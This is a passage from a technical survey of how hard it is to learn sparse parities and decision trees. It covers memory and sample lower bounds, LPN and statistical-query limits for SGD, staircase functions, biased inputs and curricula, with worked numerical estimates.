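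The result is also easy to avoid, because a learner with enough memory can store the whole sample and search for the parity with no limit on time. Storing enough noise-free examples to identify a k-bit parity takes about d·k·log d bits. For a parity on ten bits out of a thousand, 85 examples are enough, and they take up about 85,000 bits.

With less memory, the learner can guess a set of 100 positions, keep only those bits of each example, and run elimination on them, as in the last section. This takes about 10,000 bits of memory. But each attempt needs new examples, because the learner has not stored the other 900 bits of the old ones, so the 15 billion attempts use about two trillion examples instead of 140. Kol and colleagues use this kind of guessing to show that their bound is close to the best possible. With about d/(k·(log d)²) guessed positions, the memory falls below d bits and the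 number of examples is (k + log d)^O(k).

At this size, their theorem does not rule out anything. The version with explicit constants requires a number of examples m with

8m ≤ (d/(8k))^(k/30).

For d = 1000 and k = 10, the right-hand side is about 2.3, so m would have to be less than one. Like most lower bounds for trees, this one describes how the requirement grows but gives no useful number for a problem of ordinary size.

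### More memory for noisier labels

Noise makes the problem harder, so Raz's bound also holds for LPN. Garg, Kothari and colleagues (2021) proved a stronger bound in *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise*. A learner needs either Ω(d²/γ) bits of memory or exponentially many examples, where γ = 1/2 − η and η is the noise rate. For sparse secrets, both of Kol and colleagues' memory bounds also grow by a factor of 1/γ.

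At η = 0.1 this factor, 1/γ, is 2.5, so it only changes the constant. It matters in the reduction from juntas to noisy parities, where η can reach 0.4995 for juntas of ten bits, which makes 1/γ equal to 2,000.

A learner with unlimited computing time can store on the order of d/γ² examples and test every secret on them, which takes O(d²/γ²) bits of memory. Garg and colleagues conjecture that no learner can succeed with much less memory unless it uses exponentially many examples. If they are right, the factor for η = 0.4995 would be four million instead of 2,000. They expect a proof to require new methods, since their existing proof directly adapts the noise-free one.

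*New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024) applies the sparse bound to secrets with on the order of log d ones, the number relevant to trees with polynomially many leaves. No polynomial-time algorithm with O(d·(log d)^0.99/γ) bits of memory can find such a secret with more than negligible probability. This result is close to the LPN conjecture for these secrets, but it is proven only for algorithms with limited memory.

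### Several passes over the same data

All these bounds assume the learner sees each example once. People often train models on the same data several times, which can help a learner with little memory, because the first pass can prepare it for examples it will see again.

Lyu and colleagues proved that parity learning still needs on the order of d² bits of memory or exponentially many examples when the number of passes is any constant. For q passes, their memory bound is d² divided by a multiple of 100^(3^q). With two passes the divisor is on the order of 10^18, so the bound is trivial unless d is around a billion or more. The bound must weaken somewhat as q grows, because they also give an algorithm that makes q passes over O(q·d) examples and needs only O(d²/log q) bits.

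For some other learning problems, the effect of extra passes is clearer. *Multi-Pass Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Problems* (Li, Wang and Zhang, 2025) studies several natural problems in which κ bits describe the best hypothesis. It shows that a learner that makes q passes over m examples needs d·κ²/(m·q) bits of memory, up to logarithmic factors. With one pass and close to the minimum of κ examples, the bound is d·κ bits, enough to store the entire sample. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of passes, so q passes over m examples can save no more memory than q·m fresh examples would. Unlike the bound for parities, it falls gradually as the sample grows, and a learner with ten times as many examples might need a tenth of the memory.

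The newest work is about computing a known function of an unknown string, rather than learning. Garg, Sundaresan and Velusamy (2026), in *XOR-Functions and Beyond in the Random Query Model*, consider a program that repeatedly sees a random position of a d-bit string and the bit there. For the program to decide whether the two halves of the string are equal, the number of observations times its memory in bits must be at least about d², up to logarithmic factors. The proof is difficult because the same bit appears many times, so the observations are not independent, much as in training with several passes.

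None of this has improved the one-pass bound for noisy parities. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) calls the 2021 result the state of the art, and *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems* (November 2026) lists memory bounds for parity learning but none later than that result. The gap is wider for trees. Storing enough examples to identify a tree with d leaves takes on the order of d²·log d bits, while the lower bound is only about d·log d. Nobody knows how many examples a learner needs when its memory is between these two amounts.

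## What the bounds establish about networks trained by SGD

Neither restriction in the last section applies to a network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), because it computes its updates from individual examples and usually has more memory than the memory bounds require. The bounds based on LPN apply to every program, including SGD, but they bound running time. Their implications for data depend on the size of the network and the length of training.

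### Where d^h comes from

Agarwala and colleagues proved that a wide two-layer network trained by SGD learns a tree of depth h from about d^h/ε² examples. Each unit in the network's one hidden layer applies a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network outputs a weighted sum of these units' values. If there are enough hidden units with random weights, SGD can fit the data by adjusting only the output weights. Training is then linear regression on fixed features, which is a kind of kernel method.

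The number of examples that a kernel method needs depends on how large the output weights must be to express the target. To bound this, Agarwala and colleagues scale the inputs to length 1 and write the target as a sum of products of terms β·x, where β is a fixed list of weights. They then replace each β·x with |β|·y, where |β| is the length of β, and make every coefficient positive. This gives a polynomial g̃(y) in one variable, and on the order of M/ε² examples are enough, where

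√M = g̃′(1) + g̃(0).

In a tree, the scaled bits are ±1/√d. As in the Fourier expansion, each leaf contributes a product of h factors, which now have the form (1 ± √d·x_i)/2. The recipe turns each factor into (1 + √d·y)/2, and adding up the 2^h leaves cancels the halves:

g̃(y) ≤ 2^h · ((1 + √d·y)/2)^h = (1 + √d·y)^h.

The derivative at y = 1 is h·√d·(1 + √d)^(h−1). This is about h·d^(h/2) when h is well below √d, so M is about h²·d^h. For d = 1000 and h = 10, M is 1.8 × 10^32, and reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 2 × 10^34 examples, ignoring constants.

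The published proof derives M ≤ h·d^h less carefully. It bounds M by h·g̃(1), although the earlier theorem requires the square of that quantity. It also replaces (1 + √d)^h with d^h, which is roughly its square. This loose estimate nearly makes up for the missing square, so the corrected bound is larger by only a factor of about h.

Parities are essentially the worst case for this bound. A parity of h bits is d^(h/2) times the product of the corresponding scaled inputs, so the recipe gives M = h²·d^h for the parity alone.

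### How well the upper and lower bounds match

The d^Ω(h) lower bound from LPN does not determine the constant in the exponent and requires noisy labels, whereas the upper bound is for correct labels. For networks that behave like kernel methods, linear algebra gives a lower bound much closer to the upper bound, without relying on any conjecture.

With a fixed kernel, the trained network is a weighted sum of m functions, one for each training input, and the labels affect only the weights. On uniform inputs, the N parities of h bits are uncorrelated, so they act like N perpendicular vectors of length 1. The m functions span a space of at most m dimensions, which can capture on average at most m/N of the vectors' squared length. With labels of ±1, the squared error averaged over all N targets is therefore at least 1 − m/N, and getting it below ½ takes at least N/2 examples.

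For ten bits out of a thousand, that is 1.3 × 10^23 examples. Since N is about d^h/h! for small h, the number of examples these networks need grows as d^h, even when all the labels are correct.

This limit comes from the fixed features, so a network that changes its hidden units during training can avoid it. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) states a related limit for narrow networks. For any D fixed features that together have length at most 1, consider the predictors that combine them using output weights of length at most R. If D·R² is less than ε²·N, then for some parity every such predictor has a hinge loss (a common training loss) above 1 − ε, while always answering 0 gives a loss of 1. A narrow network that learns parities must therefore have learned new features.

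### Training as a program with a running time

The LPN conjecture covers every architecture, optimizer and initialization, because training a network and then reading the secret from it is itself an algorithm. The initialization may be random or designed, but it cannot depend on the secret, because the person running the algorithm does not know it.

For each example, SGD uses each weight a small, fixed number of times to compute the output and the gradient. A run with m examples, p weights and E epochs (passes over the data) therefore takes on the order of m·p·E operations. If learning takes at least T operations, then, ignoring constants,

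m ≥ T/(p·E).

Convolutional networks and transformers use the same weight at many positions, so for them p should be the number of operations per example instead. The total work also includes failed runs, so trying ten learning rates on the same data makes it ten times larger and the bound on m ten times smaller.

With ten relevant bits out of a thousand and η = 0.1, Prange's method needs about 6 × 10^14 attempts. Each attempt solves 100 equations in roughly 300,000 bit operations, so the total is about 2 × 10^20 bit operations. Suppose, for illustration, that no algorithm can solve the problem in fewer than 10^20.

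| Weights | Epochs | Examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 10^15 |
| 10 million | 1 | 10^13 |
| 10 million | 100 | 10^11 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 100 million |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The last row is useless as a bound, since even a learner with unlimited time needs about 150 examples. The conjecture puts a lower bound on the total computation in training, however a developer divides it between data, weights and epochs. It therefore doesn't rule out a network with a trillion weights that learns the ten bits from 200 noisy examples in a million epochs.

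Width weakens the bound. For example, the networks in Agarwala and colleagues' theorem have at least as many weights as examples, so the strongest lower bound the inequality can give is m ≥ √T. With T = 10^20 and one epoch, that is 10^10 examples, far below the 10^23 that follows from the fixed features.

### Theorem 15 and statistical queries

Agarwala and colleagues also give a lower bound for SGD that does not assume LPN is hard. Theorem 15, in their appendix, covers generalized decision programs, which are tree-shaped circuits whose gates can add, multiply and look up values as well as branch. With bits written as ±1, a binary tree of multiplications of depth h computes a parity of up to 2^h bits. They state that SGD needs at least 2^(2^Ω(h)) examples to learn such programs. For any other algorithm, they state nearly the same bound on "time or examples" if LPN is hard, but their proof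 of this second bound again treats noisy labels as if the program itself could produce them.

The first step in the proof for SGD is that statistical query (SQ) learners need 2^Ω(D) samples to learn parities of D bits, and the second is that SGD "can be implemented in the statistical query model". The first step needs care because the SQ bound is on the number of queries and their tolerance, not the number of samples.

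Each coordinate of an SGD gradient is an average over a batch of b examples, and such averages contain information about individual examples that an SQ oracle's answers can omit. The second step therefore does not follow just from the fact that gradients are averages over data.

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out when this matters. In their model, training rounds each gradient coordinate, which lies between −1 and 1, to a multiple of some precision ρ. The outcome depends on how ρ compares with the batch size:

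- If b·ρ² is larger than a constant times the logarithm of (steps × p/δ), an SQ learner can match SGD to within δ. It makes one query of tolerance ρ/8 for each weight at each step. The batch is so large that its sampling error disappears in the rounding.
- If ρ < 1/(8b), SGD on a suitable network can simulate any learner that uses random examples. The network's size and the number of steps are polynomial in that learner's running time.

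What SGD can do between these two ranges is unknown.

### How SGD can read single examples

The simulation works because the fraction of examples in a batch of size b that satisfy some condition is a multiple of 1/b. If the precision is fine enough, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact number of examples that satisfy it.

The network can therefore use a version of the method from the last section, which reconstructs inputs by counting how many start with a given string of bits. Each step uses a new batch, so the network extracts only one example at a time. It lengthens the string bit by bit, choosing each bit at random in proportion to the counts, until exactly one example in a batch matches. Counts of the 1s at the later positions then give the rest of that example. This takes on the order of d steps on average.

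A gradient step can count how often the examples with a given label satisfy each of a set of conditions. Let Φ(x) be a list of 0s and 1s that records which conditions x satisfies, and let the model output 1 − Φ(x)·w, with all the weights w starting at 0. The model then outputs 1 on every input, so it is wrong only on the examples labeled 0. Under squared loss, one SGD step sets w to the average of Φ over the batch, with the examples labeled 1 contributing zero. A second model of this kind handles the examples labeled 1. Circuits in the rest of the network read the stored averages and choose the next conditions. Once the network has enough examples, it can run any algorithm on them, including Gaussian elimination.

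The following table applies both conditions to common number formats, with 100,000 steps, ten million weights, δ = 0.01 and the unspecified constant set to 1.

| Format | Bits of precision | Any learner possible if the batch is below | No better than SQ if the batch is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 32 | 2 million |
| Half precision | 11 | 256 | 130 million |
| Single precision | 24 | 2 million | 9 × 10^15 |

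These figures are based on a fixed step size for precision. Real floating-point numbers are more precise near zero, where most gradients lie, so the batches in the last column would have to be even larger, and very few training runs use batches that large.

Full-batch training, which uses the whole data set at every step, can also simulate any learner that uses m examples if ρ < 1/(8m). The SQ limit applies to full-batch training only if m is larger than roughly the number of steps times the number of weights, so it never applies to a network with more weights than examples.

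### What remains of Theorem 15

The SGD part of Theorem 15 does not hold for every network. With small batches and fine precision, some network learns parities of D bits from polynomially many correctly labeled examples. But that network is very different from the ones people train. Abbe and colleagues point out that it needs a carefully constructed architecture and "an extremely particular initialization", and they do not offer their theorem as an explanation of why deep learning works.

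For large batches and coarse precision, the theorem can be rescued. If there are N possible parities, the SQ bound from the last section requires

steps × p ≥ (N − 1)·ρ²/64.

Each step uses a fresh batch of more than about 1/ρ² examples. Multiplying the two cancels ρ and leaves, up to constants and logarithms,

m × p ≥ N.

For generalized decision programs N is 2^D, so Theorem 15 holds for this kind of training as long as p is much smaller than 2^D. For ten million weights and ten bits out of a thousand, the bound is about 3 × 10^16 examples. This bound has the same form as the one from LPN, with N in place of T, but it also holds when every label is correct. In that case, the difficulty comes only from the way SGD uses data.

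### Lower bounds for ordinary SGD

In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) call the formal link between SGD and the SQ framework "tenuous". They list several problems on which standard training methods do better than SQ arguments imply, including finding a pattern hidden in a noisy tensor.

They therefore prove lower bounds for plain SGD directly, with one example per step and no added noise. One target is sin(u·x), where x has d independent Gaussian coordinates and u is an unknown vector of length √d. This is a continuous analogue of parity, because a parity of bits equals the sine of a suitable multiple of their sum. The network is a sum of hidden units without trained output weights, and its loss is minus the product of prediction and label. If the learning rate is at most 1/d and the network is not exponentially wide, the loss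 almost certainly stays extremely close to its starting value for e^(d^(1/3)) steps.

The bound is only about 22,000 steps for d = 1000, but 10^43 for d = 1,000,000. The theorem requires d to exceed an unspecified constant. It holds even if the hidden units are sine functions, in which case a single unit could represent the target.

The proof compares SGD with a random walk. The weight vectors start nearly perpendicular to u, as random vectors in many dimensions are. The average gradient there is tiny, so nearly all of each update is sampling noise. The noise pushes the weights about equally in all directions, so their alignment with u stays near 1/√d until the average gradients have had time to add up.

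A continuous analogue of a sparse parity is a product of k smooth, bounded functions with mean zero, each applied to the input's component along a different unknown direction. Barzilai and Shamir prove that SGD needs about d^(k−1) steps, and therefore about d^(k−1) examples, to learn it. The theorem covers deep networks, but only if the first layer is much narrower than the input and rare, very large gradients don't dominate training. Of these results, this one comes closest to proving that ordinary SGD needs d^Ω(k) examples for k-bit parities, but it applies to Gaussian inputs rather than bits.

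### Training runs on sparse parities

Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on parities of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30, with correct labels and a fresh batch at every step. The networks included two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units and single neurons with an oscillating activation function. They used batch sizes from 1 to 1,024 and varied the loss function and the initialization.

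Every combination succeeded within 100,000 steps. A combination counted as successful if, for at least one of four learning rates, at least five of 25 runs classified all 8,192 test inputs correctly. Transformers and the narrowest two-layer networks needed batches of at least 16. The number of steps grew roughly as d^(αk), for a small constant α that depended on the network.

In most runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose suddenly to 100%. None of a million runs succeeded very early, as a few would have if SGD were searching at random until it found the answer. The time to success depended mostly on the initial weights, and much less on the random choice of training examples.

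The explanation that Barak and colleagues propose is easiest to see with five input bits, written as ±1, and the target x1·x2. Take one hidden unit whose weights are all 1 and which outputs the sum of its inputs, or 0 if the sum is negative. Suppose training maximizes the average product of output and target. The average gradient for weight i is then half the correlation between the majority of the five bits and the target times x_i. For i = 1, the target times x_i is x2, whose correlation with the majority is 3/8. For i = 3, it is x1·x2·x3, whose correlation with the majority is −1/8. A step with learning rate r therefore raises the two relevant weights by 3r/16 and lowers the other three by r/16.

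The relevant weights therefore start to grow long before the predictions improve. The signal is much weaker for longer parities. With k relevant bits out of d, it is on the order of d^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes about d^(k−1) examples. For ten bits out of 1,001, the average gradient for a relevant weight is about 1.3 × 10^−12, and the random error falls to that size only after about 3 × 10^23 examples.

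Barak and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem for two-layer networks with about 2^k hidden units, but the theorem requires batches of about d^k examples. With that many, a single step reveals the relevant bits. They did not prove that small batches work for these networks, although small batches did work in the experiments.

### Reaching the statistical query limit

Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, reduced the number of examples to about d^(k−1). They analyzed sign-SGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, so every weight changes by the same amount. Their networks have 2^Θ(k) hidden units, and k can be as large as order √d. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), training takes O(log d) steps, each with a batch of about d^(k−1) examples.

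This matches the SQ bound of about d^k queries because each hidden unit has d weights, so every example contributes to d averages at once. For fixed k, p is proportional to d, and m × p is about d^k, the smallest power of d that the earlier inequality allows. The match ignores factors that depend only on k, and these can be large. For ten bits out of a thousand, d^(k−1) is 10^27, while N/p for a network with 2^10 hidden units is about 3 × 10^17.

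Gradient training can also reach the SQ limit for other targets. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) proves this for functions of a single weighted sum with few nonzero weights.

### Trading width for data

The inequality m × p ≥ N suggests that a wider network might need fewer examples. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) studies this for training on a fixed data set. It describes the SQ bound as a trade-off in which a learner needs a large model, a large data set, many training steps or a lot of luck. In the paper's theory and experiments, wider networks needed less data, and so did networks whose hidden units each start out connected to only a few inputs. With more hidden units, it is more likely that one of them starts out connected to the right inputs, so width works as a parallel search.

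Barak and colleagues had found that widening a network does little to speed up training. On parities of three bits out of 40, the number of training steps stopped falling once the network was wide enough, whereas a random search would have kept getting faster in proportion to the width. The two findings are compatible because theirs concerns training steps with unlimited fresh data, and the other concerns how much data a network needs.

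Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, put the trade-off between width and data into a formula. They count effective width, the number of independent functions it takes to approximate all the hidden units, so a thousand copies of one unit have an effective width of 1. In their model, an adversary may add a small error to each gradient coordinate, and the hidden units cannot change if all the answers are 0. If the permitted error corresponds to averaging over m examples, finding a k-bit parity requires, up to logarithmic factors,

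m × effective width ≥ d^(k−1).

This is the rule m × p ≥ d^k again, since each hidden unit has d weights. This form of the bound applies to networks whose initial weights are nonnegative. If the initial weights can have either sign, the proven bound is smaller by a factor of d.

A construction with small groups of inputs shows that the bound is nearly tight. Each hidden unit reads s of the d bits, and a unit that reads all but one of the relevant bits reveals the missing one. Smaller groups give a stronger signal but are less likely to contain the right bits. Take k = 3 and d = 100. If each unit reads nearly all the bits, a few units are enough, but the signal takes on the order of 10,000 examples to detect. If each unit reads ten bits, about 100 examples are enough, but the network needs a few hundred units. (Both counts leave out constants.)

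The extra width only helps the network find the relevant bits and is not needed to represent the parity. Singh and colleagues note that a network with O(k) hidden units can compute the parity once the relevant bits are known, and *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* writes noisy parity as a single neuron when k is even.

Singh and colleagues trained networks on parities of three bits out of 5, 7, 9 or 11. The effective width, summed over all training steps, grew roughly as d², as the formula predicts. With ten input bits, wider networks fit the training data faster, but beyond a certain width they took longer to become accurate on new inputs. Singh and colleagues suggest that the output weights of a very wide network fit the sample so quickly that little error remains to train the hidden units.

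Their formula treats SGD as if it averaged gradients at fixed weights, which is approximately true only while the weights are changing slowly. They leave open whether SGD has to obey an SQ-style limit or can gain more from individual examples. Abbe and colleagues had shown that some networks can gain more, so the open question is about networks with ordinary architectures and initializations.

### Small samples and small problems

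Training for many epochs is another way to use less data. Barak and colleagues found that networks trained for many passes over a fixed sample can learn a parity from far fewer than d^k examples if weight decay keeps the weights small. The network first memorizes the sample and becomes accurate on new inputs only much later, a delay called grokking. This is consistent with m ≥ T/(p·E), in which more epochs can make up for fewer examples.

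All these experiments have few enough candidate parities for exhaustive search to be practical. Even the newer tasks in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025), which compares optimizers on two-layer networks with batches of 32, have only a few hundred thousand.

| Experiment | Relevant bits | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, largest | 3 of 11 | 165 |
| Barak and colleagues, largest in the main grid | 4 of 30 | 27,405 |
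| *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* | 2 of 400 | 79,800 |
| *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* | 3 of 100 | 161,700 |
| *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* | 4 of 50 | 230,300 |

A laptop can test every candidate in any of these tasks in well under a second. For four bits out of 30, about 22 correctly labeled examples are enough to identify the parity, but 100,000 steps with batches of 32 use 3.2 million examples. The runs show that SGD can find a few relevant bits without prior information about which ones they are. They are too small to establish how the amount of computation needed grows with k, and Barak and colleagues saw the exponent worsen as d increased.

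Agarwala and colleagues trained networks on decision trees, but their experiments do not test the d^h bound either. Their inputs consist of the h variables that the tree reads and the variables of the polynomials at its leaves. Every variable is relevant, so the network does not have to find the h variables among many irrelevant ones. They used between 64 and 512 training examples per leaf, so the sample grew with the number of leaves, 2^h, rather than with d^h.

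## Training conditions that the bounds do not cover

The lower bounds based on noisy parity apply to the hardest trees of a given depth, when the inputs are uniform and the learner sees only the inputs and their labels. Many training problems are easier because they don't meet one of these conditions, and others are too small for the bounds to matter.

### Shallow trees

For d = 100 input bits and depth h = 3, d^h is only a million. A learner can find the depth-3 tree with the fewest errors on a sample by trying every bit at the root, every bit at each child, and so on. Once the root is fixed, the two parts of the sample can be searched separately, so the whole search reads the sample about d^h times. The search works whether or not the labels are noisy.

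The table assumes d = 100, η = 0.1, and a computer that reads a billion examples a second. The target is an error below 0.1 with 99% probability.

| Depth h | d^h | Examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 520 | 5 milliseconds |
| 3 | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 second |
| 4 | 100 million | 2,100 | 3.5 minutes |
| 5 | 10 billion | 4,200 | 12 hours |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 8,300 | 3 months |
| 10 | 10^20 | 133,000 | 400 million years |

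The lower bound of d^Ω(h) is too small to matter in practice in the first few rows. If the constant in the exponent is 1/2, the bound is 1,000 steps at depth 3. Even for networks with fixed features, which need at least half as many examples as there are parities, the minimum is only about 81,000 correctly labeled examples for parities of three bits out of 100. Many ordinary data sets are larger than that.

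### Staircases

Trees of the same depth can also differ greatly in difficulty. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two targets on uniform inputs, with bits written as ±1:

- x1x2x3
- x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3

Suppose a target function depends on three of d inputs, each ±1, and the learner does not know which three. Any method with fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either the parity x₁x₂x₃ or the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. A two-layer network trained by SGD can learn the sum from on the order of d examples, but it cannot learn the parity from that few.

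The second target is easier because its first term correlates x1 with the label, so the weights on x1 grow right away. Once the hidden units depend on x1, the term x1x2 produces a strong gradient for x2, and then x1x2x3 does the same for x3. With the first target, the network has to learn all three bits at once.

A function has the merged-staircase property if the parities in its Fourier expansion can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. For instance, x1 + x1x2 + x2x3 + x3x4 has the property, but x1 + x1x2 + x3x4 does not, because x3x4 adds two new bits.

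Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extend this to functions with larger jumps. The leap of a function is the largest number of new bits that any parity adds, when the parities are in the best possible order. They conjecture that SGD with a fresh example at each step needs about d^(leap − 1) examples, or about d if the leap is 1. That makes d² for x1x2x3, compared with d for the staircase. With d = 1000 and ten relevant bits, leaving out constants and logarithms, the conjecture gives these numbers of examples:

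| Target | Leap | Fixed features | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1x2…x10 | 10 | 10^30 | 10^27 |
| x1…x5 + x1…x10 | 5 | 10^30 | 10^12 |
| x1 + x1x2 + … + x1x2…x10 | 1 | 10^30 | 1,000 |

They proved a version of the conjecture only for some targets with Gaussian inputs, using a modified SGD that trains one layer at a time. In an experiment with ordinary SGD and d = 100 input bits, the target was the sum of the parities of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The error fell in stages with long plateaus between them. The network learned the last parity after roughly d^4 = 10^8 steps, compared with the 10^26 steps that the conjecture gives when that parity is the whole target.

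### Which trees are easy

If a tree reads a different bit at every node and no node has two leaves with the same label, its leap is 1. A node directly above two leaves contributes its own bit as a term. Each higher node contributes terms that add its bit to terms from below. The small tree from an earlier section, which reads x1 and then outputs x2 or x3, has the terms x2, x3, x1x2 and x1x3. The tree for a three-bit parity does not meet the first condition, because it reads x2 at two nodes and x3 at four.

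Monotone trees also have a leap of 1. In a monotone tree, changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0, so every relevant bit is correlated with the label on its own. Most functions of k bits also have a leap of 1, by the calculation of Mossel and colleagues. *Position* (2025), which argues that a theory of deep learning must take sparse structure into account, cites Mansour's 1994 result that most sparse Boolean functions are easy to learn.

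A single subtree can make a whole tree hard to learn. Suppose a tree outputs 0 if x1 is 0 and otherwise outputs the parity of h − 1 other bits. Its leap is h − 1, almost as large as for a parity of h bits.

SGD does not always learn a function of leap 1 from on the order of d examples. The general theorem for merged staircases excludes a set of coefficient values of measure zero, and Abbe and colleagues found symmetric functions with coefficients in that set that SGD does not learn from that many examples. Trees on a fixed number of bits have only finitely many possible sets of coefficients, and a finite set has measure zero, so the theorem does not guarantee that SGD learns any particular tree from that many examples.

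*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) defines a broader class of targets, called hierarchical staircase functions. This class includes functions of constant leap in which each new parity builds on only a few earlier ones.

### Biased inputs

Parities are hard on uniform inputs because no single bit is correlated with the label. This changes if the bits are biased. Suppose that the bits are independent and each has average μ in ±1 form. The covariance between a parity of k bits and any one of those bits is then

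μ^(k−1) · (1 − μ²),

while its covariance with every other bit is 0. Label noise only multiplies these covariances by 1 − 2η. A learner can therefore find the relevant bits by computing one covariance for each input bit.

The table gives the approximate number of examples this takes for ten relevant bits out of a thousand, with η = 0.1 and 99% confidence.

| How often each bit is 1 | Examples |
|---|---|
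| 50% | no number is enough |
| 45% | 10^20 |
| 40% | 5 × 10^14 |
| 30% | 2 billion |
| 20% | 1.7 million |
| 10% | 17,000 |

Parities of log2 d bits become easy to learn when the input bits are strongly biased, though a slight bias helps little. Brutzkus, Daniely and Malach (2019) proved in *ID3 Learns Juntas for Smoothed Product Distributions* that even ID3, a tree-growing heuristic that fails on parities of uniform bits, can then learn them from polynomially many correctly labeled examples. Their result requires the probability that a bit is 1 to stay a fixed distance away from 0, 1/2 and 1.

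Amit Daniely and Eran Malach showed in 2020 that gradient descent can also train a neural network to compute parities if the input distribution makes the relevant bits correlated with the label. According to Abbe and colleagues, Daniely and Malach's analysis assumes unlimited examples.

### Randomly perturbed inputs

For functions other than parities, bias alone may not be enough. In the small tree that reads x1 and outputs x2 or x3, the covariance between x1 and the label is

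(1 − μ1²) · (μ2 − μ3)/2,

where μ1, μ2 and μ3 are the averages of the three bits. If x2 and x3 are equally biased, this is 0, however strong the bias is. But such a coincidence is fragile, and shifting the averages slightly at random almost certainly removes it.

The same is true of every junta. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (Chandrasekaran and Klivans, 2025) explains the argument, which comes from earlier work. Any function can be written as x_i·g + h, where g and h do not involve x_i. If the inputs are independent, the covariance of x_i with the label is the variance of x_i times the average of g. That average is a polynomial in the averages of the other bits. If x_i is relevant, the polynomial is not identically zero, so a random shift of those averages is very unlikely to make it zero.

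In 2008, Adam Kalai and Shang-Hua Teng used this idea to learn trees of depth h in time polynomial in 2^h and d when each bit's average is randomly shifted. For trees of depth log2 d, the time is polynomial in d. In 2009, they and Alex Samorodnitsky extended the approach to DNF formulas and to agnostic learning of trees, which allows noisy labels.

The guarantee is weak for small shifts. If each average moves by at most σ, the proven lower bound on the covariance shrinks like σ^(2k). For k = 10 and σ = 0.1 this is 10^−20, and detecting a covariance that small would take about 10^40 examples. The result describes how the difficulty grows with d for a fixed shift size, so a slight irregularity in real data does not necessarily make a ten-bit parity easy to find.

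A random shift of the input distribution also helps SGD. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, prove that this shift gives most sparse functions a leap of 1. A two-layer network can then learn them with on the order of d² examples, and the exponent no longer depends on the number of relevant bits.

The bits of real inputs are rarely independent, so an irrelevant bit may be correlated with the label only because it is correlated with a relevant one. Chandrasekaran and Klivans handle this for inputs in which each bit depends directly on only a few others, its neighbors. They compare only examples in which a bit's neighbors have the same values, which removes the misleading correlations. Their algorithm learns juntas on O(log d) bits in polynomial time after a random perturbation.

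The algorithm does not contradict Vardi's lower bound for correctly labeled trees under arbitrary distributions, because it requires every bit to remain uncertain even when all the others are known. In Vardi's hard inputs, a few bits determine all the rest.

### Choosing the inputs

A learner that can ask for the label of any input can use Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm to learn trees with polynomially many leaves in polynomial time. The algorithm groups the parities by which of the first j bits they contain, and discards any group whose squared coefficients have a small sum.

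To estimate this total for one group, the learner draws two random settings of the first j bits and a single random setting of the rest. It asks for the labels of the two resulting inputs and multiplies them. It then computes the parity of the group's bits among the first j on each of the two settings, and multiplies the product of the labels by both parities. The average of the results over many such pairs estimates the group's total. An ordinary learner cannot do this because it would almost never see two random inputs that agree on hundreds of bits.

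In the earlier small tree, with d = 1000, the four coefficients each have a square of ¼. The first bit splits the parities into those that contain x1 and those that do not, and the squares in each group total ½. After the third bit, four of the eight groups have a total of ¼ and the others have 0. Each later bit splits the four remaining groups into eight, four of which have a total of 0. The learner therefore needs about 8,000 estimates to find the four coefficients among 2^1000 possible parities. In a larger tree the squares still add up to 1, so few groups can have a large total at any stage.

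Noise does not prevent this if the errors in the answers are independent. For a noisy parity, the learner can take each bit in turn, compare the labels of pairs of inputs that differ only in that bit, and take a majority vote, as in the method for recovering a secret from a hypothesis.

Sometimes the data contain such comparisons without any queries. Chandrasekaran and Klivans describe a line of work in which the examples are successive steps of a random walk. If each step flips one random bit, any two neighboring examples form such a comparison. About 100,000 consecutive examples would then be ample to find a noisy parity among 1,000 bits.

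### Curricula

A curriculum presents easier examples before harder ones. For a parity, the easier examples can be the biased inputs in the table above. A learner that starts with inputs whose bits are 1 only 10% of the time can find ten relevant bits from about 17,000 noisy examples. It can then predict labels on uniform inputs, because the parity is the same. The curriculum's designer does not need to know the secret, but must be able to get labels for the biased inputs. Cornacchia and colleagues cite earlier work on such curricula for single parities.

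Abbe and colleagues point out that staircases act as a curriculum even when nobody orders the examples. The short parities are easier to learn, and learning them makes the longer ones easier.

### Training on intermediate steps

A teacher who knows the secret can also show how to compute each answer. Suppose the relevant bits are x3, x7 and x9, with values 1, 0 and 1. The teacher adds them modulo 2, one at a time, and writes down the running totals 1, 1 and 0. Adding two neighboring totals modulo 2 recovers the bit that was added between them, so the learner only has to identify one relevant bit at each step.

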